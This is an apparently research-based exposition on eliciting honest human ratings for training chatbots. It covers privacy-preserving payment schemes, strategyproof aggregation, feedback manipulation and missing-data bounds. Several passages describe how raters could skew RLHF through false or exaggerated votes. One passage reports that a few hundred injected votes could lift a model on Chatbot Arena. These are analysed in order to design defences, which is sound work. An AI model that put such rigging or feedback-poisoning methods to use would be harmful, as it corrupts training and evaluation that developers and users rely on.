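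In one of their auctions, each person names a price. The analyst buys from the cheapest sellers and pays each of them the lowest price it rejected. If five people ask for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 cents and the analyst needs four of them, the four lowest bidders get 90 cents each. The person who asked for 20 cents would gain nothing by asking for 50, and would lose the sale by asking for more than 90.

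The auction limits selection bias by buying from nearly everyone. If 900 out of 1,000 people sell, the analyst adds 50 to the count, as if half of the missing 100 had the condition. Their absence can then throw the count off by at most 50. Ghosh and Roth prove that any accurate method must buy some privacy from almost everyone.

But an asking price can itself reveal private information. If someone wants far more for their medical data after visiting an oncologist, the analyst can guess why. Similarly, a rater who wants an extra 70 cents to answer a question about employers probably prefers A.

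Ghosh and Roth prove that no auction with finite payments can produce a useful estimate if it must keep both asking prices and answers private, it must fully compensate everyone, and there is no limit on how highly people may value their privacy.

The proof starts with the minimum privacy that people must give up. Distinguishing a group in which everyone has the condition from one in which nobody does requires privacy losses that add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If everyone values a unit of privacy at $4,000, total compensation must be at least $1,151.

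But the total payment must not reveal the asking prices. Under differential privacy, any total that is possible with one set of prices must be possible with every other set. So if the auction could cost $1,000, it could also cost $1,000 when people need $1,151, and someone would go uncompensated. The same argument rules out any finite total, because people could always value their privacy more highly. A maximum price would avoid the contradiction, but anyone who wanted more would stay away, which would bring back the selection bias.

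Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, extend the result to looser definitions of privacy and to cases where nobody outside sees the payments. They point out that an analyst could secretly pay people whatever they asked and still get an accurate total. But people would then ask for more than they needed, so the result depends on requiring them to state their prices honestly.

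### Ways around the impossibility result

Nissim and colleagues avoid the result by assuming that one answer is clearly more sensitive, and that people mind revealing their price only because it might suggest that answer. These assumptions fit the monitoring question, where only A is risky, but not a topic on which raters might fear giving either answer.

This method fully compensates everyone within a fixed budget. People who value their privacy above a certain limit get complete privacy, which makes the count less accurate. With $1,000 for 1,000 people and ε = 0.1, the limit is $5 per unit of ε. If 50 people are above it, the count can be wrong by about 50, or five percentage points, plus the random noise.

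Nissim and colleagues also describe a method by Fleischer and Lyu, who assume that the analyst already knows how privacy costs are distributed among people with each answer. The method fails if the analyst is wrong about that distribution, and a collector is unlikely to know how frightened A's supporters are before asking anyone.

*Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2012) uses rising offers instead of asking people to name their price. A surveyor makes a fixed offer to a random group of people. If too few accept, the surveyor makes a higher offer to a new group, and continues until nearly everyone in a group accepts. The surveyor then uses only that last group's answers.

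In the monitoring example, 500 of the first 1,000 raters would accept 50 cents, 800 of the next 1,000 would accept 65, and all of a third 1,000 would accept 95. The surveyor would pay $1,720 in total, including payments to the people who accept in the first two rounds. Nobody gains by holding out for a better offer, since each person gets only one offer.

Refusing still reveals something, because only A's supporters turn down 50 cents. Ligett and Roth add noise to the number of acceptances, which limits what an observer can learn from one refusal but doesn't remove the risk. A person can therefore end up worse off just because someone asked. Ligett and Roth accept this possibility, which is part of how they avoid the impossibility result. They call the first stage of their method the "Harassment Mechanism". This stage also needs a steady supply of new people, whereas a collector's regular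 raters can tell each other that the price is going up.

### Answers that nobody can verify

*Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) covers the case where people can lie about their answers as well as refuse to give them. It combines peer prediction with noise, because ordinary peer prediction payments reveal a rater's answer to other raters as well as to the collector. If raters are paid for matching a peer, a rater who voted for A and gets nothing knows that the peer voted for B.

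Their method bases each payment on everyone else's answers together:

1. Each person answers yes or no, or declines. The surveyor counts a refusal as a no.
2. The surveyor adds random noise to the number of yes answers. The noise is typically about 1/ε votes.
3. The surveyor turns each person's answer into a prediction. For example, if people who would say yes expect 60% of others to agree and people who would say no expect 40%, a yes becomes a prediction of 60%.
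4. Each person who answered gets a payment that depends on how close the prediction is to the noisy share of yes answers among the others.

With 1,000 people and ε = 0.06, the noise typically changes the count by about 17 votes. This hides any single vote but moves the share by less than two percentage points, so an honest answer still gives the better prediction.

The surveyor chooses a cost per unit of ε, called τ, that covers nearly everyone, then scales the payments so that an honest person earns at least ε × τ on average and a liar earns nothing or loses money. Ghosh and colleagues prove that there is then an equilibrium in which everyone with a cost below τ takes part and answers honestly. The surveyor never asks people for their price, so an asking price can't reveal anything about them.

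Suppose τ is $1 and covers 95% of people, and the surveyor wants an estimate within ten percentage points of the true value about 95% of the time. With 1,000 people, the surveyor needs an ε of about 0.06 and must pay an average of at least 6 cents per person, or $60 in total. With 10,000 people, ε falls to 0.006 and the minimum total stays at $60.

The total can fall further if people care only about how much the published result would change an observer's beliefs about them. The minimum is then about $14 for 1,000 people and $1.44 for 10,000. Actual payments must be somewhat higher than these minimums, and the model leaves out the cost of approaching people and the effort of answering. τ could also be far above $1 for frightened raters.

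The guarantee covers everything except a person's own payment, which has to depend on their answer to reward honesty, so anyone who sees the payment can learn something about the answer. Ghosh and colleagues also assume that people trust the surveyor and worry only about other participants and outsiders. A company whose raters distrust it could have an independent custodian act as the surveyor, collecting the answers, adding the noise and making the payments. As in the candy game, the custodian would need to know in advance how people's answers are related.

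### A collector that nobody trusts

Wang, Ying and Zhang (2016), in *The Value of Privacy*, drop the assumption of a trusted surveyor. Each person chooses how much to randomize their own answer before sending it. The collector sees only the reported answers and can't tell how anyone produced them.

In this model, the collector wants to learn a fact, such as which of two answers is better. Each rater's opinion is right with probability θ (theta), which is above one half. A rater who reports at privacy level ε bears a privacy cost g(ε), which rises as the report reveals more.

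Wang and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, each rater either uses symmetric randomized response, which swaps both answers equally often, or sends a report unrelated to their opinion. An example shows why a lopsided strategy doesn't benefit the rater. Suppose a rater reports A 90% of the time when they prefer A and 60% of the time when they prefer B. They could get the same rates by tossing a coin, always reporting A on heads and telling the truth 80% of the time on tails.

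The lopsided strategy's average payment is therefore halfway between the payments for telling the truth 80% of the time and for always reporting A. But it gives up as much privacy as telling the truth 80% of the time (ε = 1.39). If telling the truth 80% of the time earns more than always reporting A, the rater should use that strategy instead of the lopsided one. Otherwise, the rater should always report A, which gives up no privacy.

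The collector can't buy reports at privacy level ε for less than this average payment:

minimum payment = g′(ε) × (e^ε + 1)/e^ε × [θ(e^ε + 1)/(2θ − 1) − 1]

Here g′(ε) is the extra privacy cost for each extra unit of ε. If g is 10 cents times ε and θ is 0.8, reports at ε = 1 cost the collector at least 54 cents each, although the rater's privacy cost is only 10 cents.

### Why 10 cents of privacy costs 54 cents

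If the collector paid a flat 10 cents for the lost privacy, raters could take the money and report at random. The payment has to depend on the report and make ε = 1 more attractive than any other level.

Suppose the collector knows which answer is better, and raters think each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The cheapest scheme then pays 85 cents for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one. The table shows what a rater gets at each privacy level.

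| Privacy level (ε) | Reports that match the rater's opinion | Average payment | Privacy cost | What the rater keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 50% | 42.4 cents | 0 | 42.4 cents |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 48.6 cents | 5 cents | 43.6 cents |
| 1 | 73.1% | 54.1 cents | 10 cents | 44.1 cents |
| 2 | 88.1% | 61.8 cents | 20 cents | 41.8 cents |
| 3 | 95.3% | 65.4 cents | 30 cents | 35.4 cents |

A rater could earn most of the 54 cents by reporting at random. The collector can't recover that money because the model doesn't allow fines. If the collector could pay 42 cents for a correct report and charge 42 cents for a wrong one, random reports would earn nothing on average, and about 12 cents per rater would be enough.

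The collector doesn't know which answer is better, so Wang and colleagues have it compare each report with the majority answer from the other raters. With 100 other raters at ε = 1, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. As the number of raters grows, the average payment quickly approaches the minimum.

They also study the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy. A nearly optimal method is to buy the privacy level that gives the most information per dollar, then adjust the number of raters. The monitoring example shows a similar pattern. In the next table, θ is 0.7 to match the 70–30 split, and privacy still costs 10 cents per unit of ε. The target margin of error is the same as for 1,000 direct, honest answers.

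| Privacy level (ε) | Raters needed | Minimum payment each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19,660 | $0.584 | $11,500 |
| 1 | 5,380 | $0.753 | $4,050 |
| 2 | 1,860 | $1.553 | $2,900 |
| 3 | 1,260 | $3.769 | $4,750 |

The collector can pay raters little for very private reports, but it needs too many of them. At ε = 3, where reports are less private, it needs fewer raters but has to pay each one too much.

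### How fragile the payments are

The 85-cent scheme works only if the collector knows the privacy cost quite precisely. A more frightened rater, whose cost is 13 cents per unit of ε instead of 10, does best by reporting at random. If all of A's supporters did this while B's supporters kept reporting at ε = 1, the data would no longer reflect the opinions of A's supporters, even though they still took part, and the corrected estimate for A would fall from 70% to 35%.

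Wang and colleagues show that their results also hold when privacy costs differ between people, as long as the collector knows each person's cost. This assumption limits the result's use here, because a collector that knew who was afraid to vote for A would have little need to ask them. Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition*, instead ask people how much they value privacy and set payments that make it in their interest to answer truthfully. But they assume that the collector can verify the data and that privacy costs are unrelated to people's answers. Their method can also give more weight to people who care less about privacy, which in the monitoring example would mean B's supporters. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) extends this work with an auction run by a broker, and suggests adding secure aggregation to protect the data itself.

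Wang and colleagues' model leaves out the effort of rating. At ε = 1, a rater who reports an informed opinion keeps only about 2 cents more than one who clicks at random, so nobody would spend 20 cents' worth of effort reading the outputs. To make reading worthwhile, the collector would have to raise the payment for a correct report from 85 cents to about $1.75. The average payment would then be about $1.29, and raters would choose an ε of about 2.1.

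The model also depends on each comparison having a shared correct answer, but many comparisons are matters of taste. The minimum payment rises steeply as raters disagree more. At ε = 1, it is 54 cents when θ is 0.8, $1.39 when θ is 0.6, and $2.66 when θ is 0.55.

As with other peer prediction schemes, raters can do better by all giving the safe answer, B. Everyone then matches the majority and earns 85 cents without losing any privacy, compared with the 44 cents they would keep by giving informative answers.

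Wang and colleagues assume that raters care only about their average gain, but a real rater might dislike a 64% chance of 85 cents and a 36% chance of nothing. This problem is fairly easy to reduce by paying each rater for many unrelated items. Total pay for 100 such items would average $54 and typically vary by about $4.

Raters who don't trust the collector with their answers still have to trust it to pay, which is a more serious problem. The collector announces the majority answer, so a rater who gets no bonus can't tell whether their report really differed from the majority or the collector lied. If raters think the collector will pay less than about 79% of the bonuses it owes, they do best by reporting at random. A custodian could hold the money in advance and calculate the majority from the randomized reports.

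### Measuring the price

All of these methods require the collector to measure what raters would charge. *A Market for Unbiased Private Data* (2012) cites several experiments on the value of personal data, including one on location privacy by Cvrcek and colleagues (2006). But what people charge for their location is a poor guide to what they would charge for an opinion about employers, especially if they depend on the collector for work.

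The collector could offer randomly chosen raters 5, 20 or 50 cents to give a direct answer instead of a randomized one. Suppose that 40% accept 5 cents, 60% accept 20 and 85% accept 50. About a quarter of raters would then need between 20 and 50 cents, and 15% would need more than 50. The collector could make the same offers for the harmless question about tides to estimate how much of these amounts is for ordinary inconvenience.

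The offers must be real. A custodian should make them and report only totals, because a refusal suggests that the rater prefers A. The results will probably underestimate how much raters must be paid to answer honestly, because a rater who plans to vote falsely for B can accept 5 cents without worrying.

High pay might also make raters suspicious. The German students who received a long confidentiality leaflet expected more threatening questions, and an unusually generous fee could have the same effect. Suppose a rater sees a 10% chance of $4 worth of harm, which is an expected harm of 40 cents. If raising the pay from 50 cents to $1 makes the rater put the chance at 25%, the expected harm rises to $1, an increase of 60 cents for only 50 cents more pay.

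To test whether higher pay makes raters think a task is riskier, the collector could offer two random groups different pay for the same task and ask them, before they start, how likely an outsider is to see their answers. If the better-paid group gives higher estimates, the collector could pay the same rate for sensitive and harmless items, so that raters can't tell from the pay which questions are dangerous.

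## Handling raters who want to steer the model

Extra pay can make up for the harm that an honest answer might do to a rater, but it does little to change the vote of a rater who lies because of how the model will affect other people. For example, a rater who has nothing to fear personally from an honest vote might think answer B is better argued than answer A, but vote for A to keep chatbots from defending workplace monitoring.

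### Why privacy and bonuses don't remove the motive

In the simplified two-answer model used earlier, a false vote that takes A, the answer critical of monitoring, from 700 votes to 701 raises the trained model's chance of giving A by only 0.06 percentage points. But if the chatbot answers the question 10 million times, it will give A about 6,000 more times. A rater who values each of those answers at a hundredth of a cent gains 60 cents' worth of satisfaction by lying. That outweighs the bonus-penalty payment in the earlier example, which at $0.50 a unit made honesty worth 40 cents more than a lie.

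A larger bonus may not outweigh the rater's stake in steering the model, because that stake grows with the number of people who use the model, while the bonus has to come out of the budget for a single rating. Bargaining experiments by Treiman and colleagues also showed that some people care more about the result than the money.

Pseudonyms and custodians hide who cast a vote, which makes a dishonest rater harder to find, but they don't reduce the vote's weight. Randomized response doesn't reduce it either. At ε = 1, a rater who lies by switching from B to A adds only 0.46 reports of A on average, but after the collector corrects for the random swaps, the lie counts as one full vote again.

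Raters who can decline a project have an honest way to avoid helping it, but a rater who wants to change the model has a reason to stay. Checks for careless answers won't catch this rater, who reads everything. The remaining option is to combine the ratings differently, so that the rater gains less by lying.

### Means and medians

Exaggeration is easiest to see when raters give numbers. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a user who scores a response 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards the user's real opinion.

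Suppose five raters say, on a scale from 0 to 100, how critical a chatbot should be of monitoring. Their true views are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90. The table shows what happens when the rater who wants 60 reports different numbers.

| Number reported by the rater who wants 60 | All five reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (honest) | 30, 40, 50, 60, 90 | 54 | 50 |
| 90 | 30, 40, 50, 90, 90 | 60 | 50 |
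| 20 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 90 | 46 | 40 |

If the collector uses the mean, the rater can get exactly the result they want by reporting 90. If it uses the median, any report above 50 changes nothing, and any report below 50 either changes nothing or moves the result further from 60. The same reasoning applies to the other four raters, so none of them can gain by lying, as long as each prefers a result closer to their own number.

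The median does this by ignoring how strong each rater's view is. It would still be 50 if the most critical rater had wanted 61 instead of 90.

### Models with many features

Researchers often describe each chatbot answer by a list of features, such as tone, length and accuracy, and assume that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of them. The collector could then take the median of the raters' weights for each feature separately, but this doesn't always prevent manipulation.

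| Rater | Weight on plain language | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the model can write plainly or in detail, but not both. The raters' median weight is higher for detail than for plain language. Rater 1 likes both but prefers plain language, and so pretends to put no weight on detail. The median weight on detail then falls from 4 to 1, and the collector builds a plain-language model. Rater 1's satisfaction rises from 4 to 5, and Rater 2's falls from 6 to 3.

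Rater 1 gains by lying only because the model has to trade off plainness against detail. If it could be both plain and detailed, the medians would favour doing both.

### How one rater can distort the result

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters who care about the final model and choose their comparisons to influence it. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. They show that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One maximises raters' total satisfaction, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off rater.

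Their example for the total-satisfaction method has two raters and two possible models. Model a gives each rater 0.5 units of satisfaction, for a total of 1. Model b gives one rater 0.75 and the other nothing, so the method should choose a. But the rater who prefers b can answer comparisons as if they strongly disliked the feature that the other rater values. Model a then appears to give the rater who prefers b nothing, so its total falls to 0.5, below b's 0.75, and the method chooses b.

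Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited data. In a case like theirs, ten raters each get 0.1 units of satisfaction from model a, and an eleventh gets 0.01 from model b. Model b also has a feature that none of them cares about. If the eleventh rater pretends to value that feature at slightly more than 1 unit, the method chooses b. Total satisfaction falls from 1 to 0.01, while the eleventh rater gains 0.01. This is a worst case, built around ten people with weak preferences, and doesn't show how much damage a typical dishonest rater would do.

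Making a method fully strategyproof can also greatly reduce the total value raters get from the result. Suppose five raters each have a different favourite model, worth 1 unit to them and almost nothing to the others, and all five value a compromise model at 0.99. The compromise gives 4.95 units in total. But Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible outcomes, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two outcomes. Following one rater here gives about 1 unit, roughly a fifth of the compromise's total. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best total, even if it uses chance.

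### The median-based method and its price

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can combine features freely, so that making it plainer never forces it to be less detailed. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that would also be plausible, given the limited data.
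3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters, for every plausible combination.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Raters can gain by lying only because the collector has to estimate their reported weights, and an estimation error can shift the median in a way that rewards a lie. The most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The comparisons also have to cover the whole range of models that a lie could produce. If no comparison tests how much a rater cares about detail, for example, the limit is much looser.

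The price is lower satisfaction. With k raters, the shortfall from the best possible average is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

times factors for how well the data covers the best model. Doubling the number of raters shrinks the first term by 29% but doubles the second. To keep the second term from growing, each rater has to do four times as many comparisons, so the total work rises eightfold.

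The first term also depends on the median getting close to the mean as the collector adds raters. That is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically around the mean, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 70% of raters put a weight of +1 on criticising monitoring and 30% put a weight of −4 on it. The mean is −0.5, but the median stays at +1 no matter how many raters the collector adds. The method would produce a critical model, even though an uncritical one would give more satisfaction in total.

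To protect raters' privacy, a custodian could estimate the weights and pass on only the medians.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, though it isn't strategyproof. The analysis assumes that each group cares only about how often the model gives the group's favourite answer. Under that assumption, a group does best to name its favourite truthfully.

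### Voting on each comparison

Most developers pool everyone's comparisons instead of estimating weights for each rater. This leaves less room for exaggeration because each vote counts once. If A and B are the only possible answers, a rater who wants the model to give A can do no better than vote for A.

With three answers, raters can help their favorite by lying about the other two. Suppose 100 raters judge every pair among A, B and C. Forty rank them A, B, C, and sixty rank them B, A, C. B wins 160 votes across its two comparisons, A wins 140 and C wins none. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by total votes, so B comes first. If the forty who prefer A pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 120 and A comes first, although nobody changed a vote between A and B. Only 21 of the forty would need to lie for A to come first.

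Ranking outputs by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count, which can give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this incentive as a reason to jointly design the incentives, the sampling and the method of combining votes, instead of treating ratings as passive data.

Lying about B and C helps the dishonest raters only because the model will always give the top-ranked answer. If the model sometimes had to choose between B and C, they would get more of C, which they like least. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea and proves that deciding each comparison by its own vote is strategyproof, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely to win. Ordinary RLHF has this property if raters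 always choose the answer they prefer, the model faces the same comparisons in use as in training, and the model chooses at random according to its fitted probabilities. Developers who train a model to exaggerate the majority view, as in the two-answer example, don't meet these conditions.

Another strategyproof rule picks a rater at random for each question and answers as that rater would. Your vote then matters only when the rule picks you, so you have no reason to misstate it. On the monitoring question, the model would give A 70% of the time and B 30%. Developers can build this behaviour into a single model instead of building one for each rater.

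The random rule can do badly when a few people strongly prefer one option and most people slightly prefer another. In theory, there is no limit to how much satisfaction it can lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the loss using real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 people. The loss was limited in all four datasets, although on the chatbot data some people would have been better off with a model that chose at random. The calculations treated the recorded choices as honest, and they depend on how well a short list of features, 15 for the chatbot answers, captures people's preferences.

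### Charging for influence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, propose charging for influence over the model. They consider a company that trains one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals or the departments of a firm. Each group reports its size and a reward model describing its preferences, and the company maximises the groups' total satisfaction, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much. They prove that, without payments, groups can usually gain by exaggerating.

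Their solution adapts a standard auction payment, known as VCG, in which each group pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose the legal department would pay $60 to have model M instead of N, while two other departments would pay $30 and $20 for N. M wins by $60 to $50, and the legal department pays the $50 that the others lose. Claiming that M is worth $100 would change neither the outcome nor the charge. If M were worth only $40 to the legal department, the department could still win by claiming $60, but it would pay $10 more than M is worth to it.

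To calculate each group's charge, the company has to train another model without that group, so 1,000 individual raters would require 1,000 extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early, which keeps honesty the best choice for raters but can produce negative charges. Reusing models saved during the main run takes less compute, but then honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed to be the best choice.

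They tested the payment formula with the language model Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones, and in another, the groups differed over the quality and faithfulness of summaries. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its differences from the other group got a model that suited it better. When the groups had to pay according to the formula, honesty was best in every case tested. Existing reward models stood in for the groups, so the experiment shows that the formula works, but not how people would respond to it.

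This payment would be hard to use with distrustful raters because they would have to put a price on their objections and pay the company they object to. The collector could instead give everyone a fixed fee and subtract the charge from it. The fee wouldn't depend on a rater's own report, so the incentive to report honestly would remain. But poorer raters would still find influence harder to afford, and every rater would have to trust the company's calculation.

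### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, use influence itself as the reward. In each round, raters give the probability that one answer is right. The platform later learns the truth and multiplies each rater's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error)

where α sets how quickly weights change. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that a road is congested. Reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.30. The honest report therefore keeps more weight on average. The exact rule matters, because a rule that gives full weight to any report within 20 points of the truth would encourage a rater who is 60% sure to report at least 80%.

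As the number of rounds grows, the platform's average error approaches that of its best rater or falls below it. In a simulation with five raters and 500 rounds, the most accurate rater ended up with over 90% of the weight. Hao and Duan also trained the language model GPT-2 to judge whether radio channels were busy, and reported better results than with rival methods. The reports in that test came from radio measurements, not people's opinions. Their 2024 paper used summaries of Reddit posts but generated the preferences randomly.

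The method works for traffic because road sensors eventually measure the true answer, but there is no such measurement for whether a chatbot should defend workplace monitoring. The 2024 paper instead treats customers' later experience as the truth, which would give less weight to raters whose tastes differ from most customers'. Weighting raters by how much they agree with each other would also fail, because they could gain weight by copying the majority, as Hao and Duan show.

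They also assume that raters want as much weight as possible. A rater who opposes the model wants weight only to steer it. Such a rater could be accurate on checkable questions, such as those about traffic, and still lie on contested ones, such as those about monitoring, so weight earned on the first kind should not carry over to the second.

Whether the median works also depends on what raters want. It protects against raters who want the result to be close to their own view. But Hao and Duan (2024) argue that it encourages lying when raters want the system to select their own number, because those raters try to guess where the middle will be.

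### Public rankings and feedback buttons

Anyone can vote in some public rankings of AI models, including people with a stake in the result. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to test how easily false votes could change the ranking. A few hundred new votes, at most about 0.05% of that total, were enough to move a chosen model up.

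A few votes can change the ranking partly because neighbouring models can be almost tied. On the usual Elo scale, a two-point lead means people should prefer the higher-ranked model just 50.3% of the time. The ranking system also estimates all the scores together, so a vote can affect models that weren't in the comparison. The researchers added false votes to historical data, so their result shows the ranking was vulnerable, but not that anyone had manipulated it this way. They tested several defences and concluded that the problem needs more work.

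The collector can report models as tied when their scores are too close to separate, which removes much of the reward for a small manipulation. Limiting votes per account and looking for sudden changes in voting patterns can also help. However, strict identity checks would make raters fear exposure again, and deleting unusual votes would discard the honest votes of raters with minority views.

It is harder to tell how often people give chatbot developers false feedback, because an insincere thumbs down looks the same as a sincere one. A small group could have a large effect, since so few users rate anything. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations about workplace monitoring and users rate 1% of them, with 700 thumbs up and 300 down. If 100 organised users add three false thumbs down each, approval falls from 70% to 54%. If the developer counted only one rating per account on each topic,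 approval would fall only to 64%, assuming the honest ratings all came from different users.

A stronger defence is to ask a random sample of users to rate a conversation, and to keep those ratings separate from volunteered ones. An organised group can't choose to be in the sample. If volunteers are much more negative than the sample, the developer should look for the reason before discarding anything, because people with a real complaint are also more likely to volunteer.

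### Organised refusal and protest

Raters who object to a collector can also act together against it, either by openly refusing to work or by secretly agreeing to give false ratings. Open refusal usually distorts the results less, as it does when individual raters decline a project.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 raters think A is the better answer and the rest think B is. Of the 1,000, 200 object to the monitoring project, and 150 of those objectors prefer A. If all the objectors openly refuse to rate, A gets 550 of the remaining 800 votes, or 68.8%, close to the true 70%. If they secretly vote for the answer they think is worse, A gets 600 of 1,000 votes, or 60%.

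False ratings cancel the votes of raters who answered honestly, and they may lead the model to give worse answers to users who had no part in the dispute. They also put no pressure on the company as a protest, because a collector that sees that 60% of raters chose A can't tell that anyone objected, let alone why.

Raters may be among the few people outside the company who see how a model is developing before its release. Many don't know whom they are working for, so they never had a chance to turn down the work because of its purpose. They can lose their accounts if they complain, and a collector that offers no safe way to object helps make secret protest attractive. Treating their objections as noise would also discard useful information about the product.

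How much weight an objection deserves depends on why the collector asked for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between treating raters as an extension of the designers, as a source of evidence, and as people with some authority over the result. If raters extend the designers' judgement, a protest vote is a failure to follow instructions. If their ratings are evidence, a false vote makes that evidence less reliable, although the objection may be worth knowing. If they have authority over the model, the collector has to listen to their objections. The paper notes that developers often leave their reasons for such design choices partly or entirely unstated.

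Even raters with authority share it with others, which gives them a reason to object openly instead of secretly overriding everyone else. But the collector can reasonably expect them to do so only if objecting is safe and can change something.

The form could include a separate button marked "I object to this task or its purpose", with space for a reason. Raters who use it would receive the same pay and could still rate the answers. An independent custodian would store the objections separately from the ratings, remove identifying details, and publish the number of objections along with the collector's replies. The collector could also commit to a threshold. For instance, if 10% of raters objected to a project, the collector would not train on their ratings until an outside panel had reviewed the project's purpose.

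The form can also ask two questions instead of one: "Which answer is better for the person who asked?" and "Which answer should this company's chatbot give?" The rater who admires B but doesn't want chatbots to defend monitoring can then choose B for the first and A for the second. The collector should say in advance how it will use the responses to each question, because raters who think it will ignore the second will keep using the first to protest. Raters can still answer the second question strategically, so it needs a voting rule that is hard to manipulate, such as a simple majority vote between A and B.

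The collector can test whether the objection button reduces false votes by showing it to a random half of the raters. If similar numbers in both halves rate the answers, a difference in A's share would suggest that some votes in the half without the button were protests. No difference could mean that there was little protest voting, or that raters didn't believe anyone would read their objections. The collector can learn more by answering the first objections publicly, acting on the justified ones, and repeating the test.

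## Analysing ratings when some are missing or false

Even with strong privacy, well-designed pay and a safe way to object, some raters will refuse questions and others will lie. The analysis has to show what conclusions the remaining answers can support. The easiest problems to start with are those the collector can measure, such as carelessness and deliberate random swaps. Missing and false answers come next, because the results there depend more on assumptions.

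### Recording invitations as well as answers

Suppose again that half of the 700 raters who prefer A refuse the workplace-monitoring question, leaving 650 answers, 350 of them for A. If the collector stores only the answers, its file shows that 53.8% of raters prefer A, with no sign that anyone is missing. If it also logs all 1,000 invitations, it knows that 350 raters are missing and that it has to account for them.

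For each invitation, the log should record the date, the question, the pay offered, any reminders and the outcome. It should distinguish a page that failed to load from a click on "I would rather not say". A refusal can be a clue to a rater's opinion, so an independent custodian should keep the log and give the collector only counts.

The log should also show each rater's vendor and team, because people who work under the same conditions may make similar errors. In an example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in teams of 200. If teammates' answers have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the margin of error on an even split is about 14 percentage points instead of three. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate AI outputs.

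### Undoing carelessness and random swaps

Random guesses and random swaps both pull a result towards 50%, so one formula can reverse both:

true share = 1/2 + (reported share − 1/2) / (η × (2p − 1))

η is the raters' average care level, and p is the chance that the randomizer passes on the true choice. Without a randomizer, p is 1. If η is 0.7, the formula corrects a reported share of 64% to 70%. If the collector also uses randomized response at ε = 1, the reported share is 56.5% and the formula again gives 70%, but the margin of error with 1,000 raters is 9.5 points.

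The collector can estimate η by repeating harmless questions, but the correction assumes that A's and B's supporters are equally careful. If 70% of raters prefer A, but 30% of A's supporters guess at random while all of B's supporters answer carefully, A gets 59.5% of the votes. The average η is then 0.79, and the correction puts A's support at 62% instead of 70%.

### Putting limits on the missing answers

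Of the 1,000 invited raters, 350 chose A, 300 chose B and 350 didn't answer. A's true share is 35% if all the missing raters prefer B, and 70% if they all prefer A. Without assumptions about the missing raters, the collector can say only that the true share lies between these figures. The range is 35 points wide because 35% of the answers are missing, and inviting more people won't narrow it if they refuse at the same rate.

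Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, recommend reporting the midpoint of such a range, here 52.5%, because it keeps the worst possible error small. They also propose a total margin of error, which combines chance variation with the most damage that the missing answers could do. With N answers and a response rate of R, it is

total margin of error = 1/2 × √(R²/N + (1 − R)²)

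This comes to 17.5 points in the example. The usual margin of error, which covers only chance, is 3.8 points.

Limits like these can be too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski discuss a 2024 New York Times/Siena College poll in which pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 respondents. The stated margin of error was 2.8 points, but the formula above gives about 49. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case limits for surveys in 1953 and abandoned them as too conservative. Horowitz and Manski (1995) returned to the idea, pointing out that limits don't need the untestable assumptions about the missing people that exact estimates usually require.

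The collector can add assumptions one at a time and show what each of them does to the range.

| Assumption about the 350 missing answers | A's true share |
|---|---|
| None | 35% to 70% |
| A site fault lost 100 of them at random | 38.9% to 66.7% |
| Refusers prefer A at least as often as people who answered | 53.8% to 70% |
| Refusers have the same preferences as people who answered | 53.8% |

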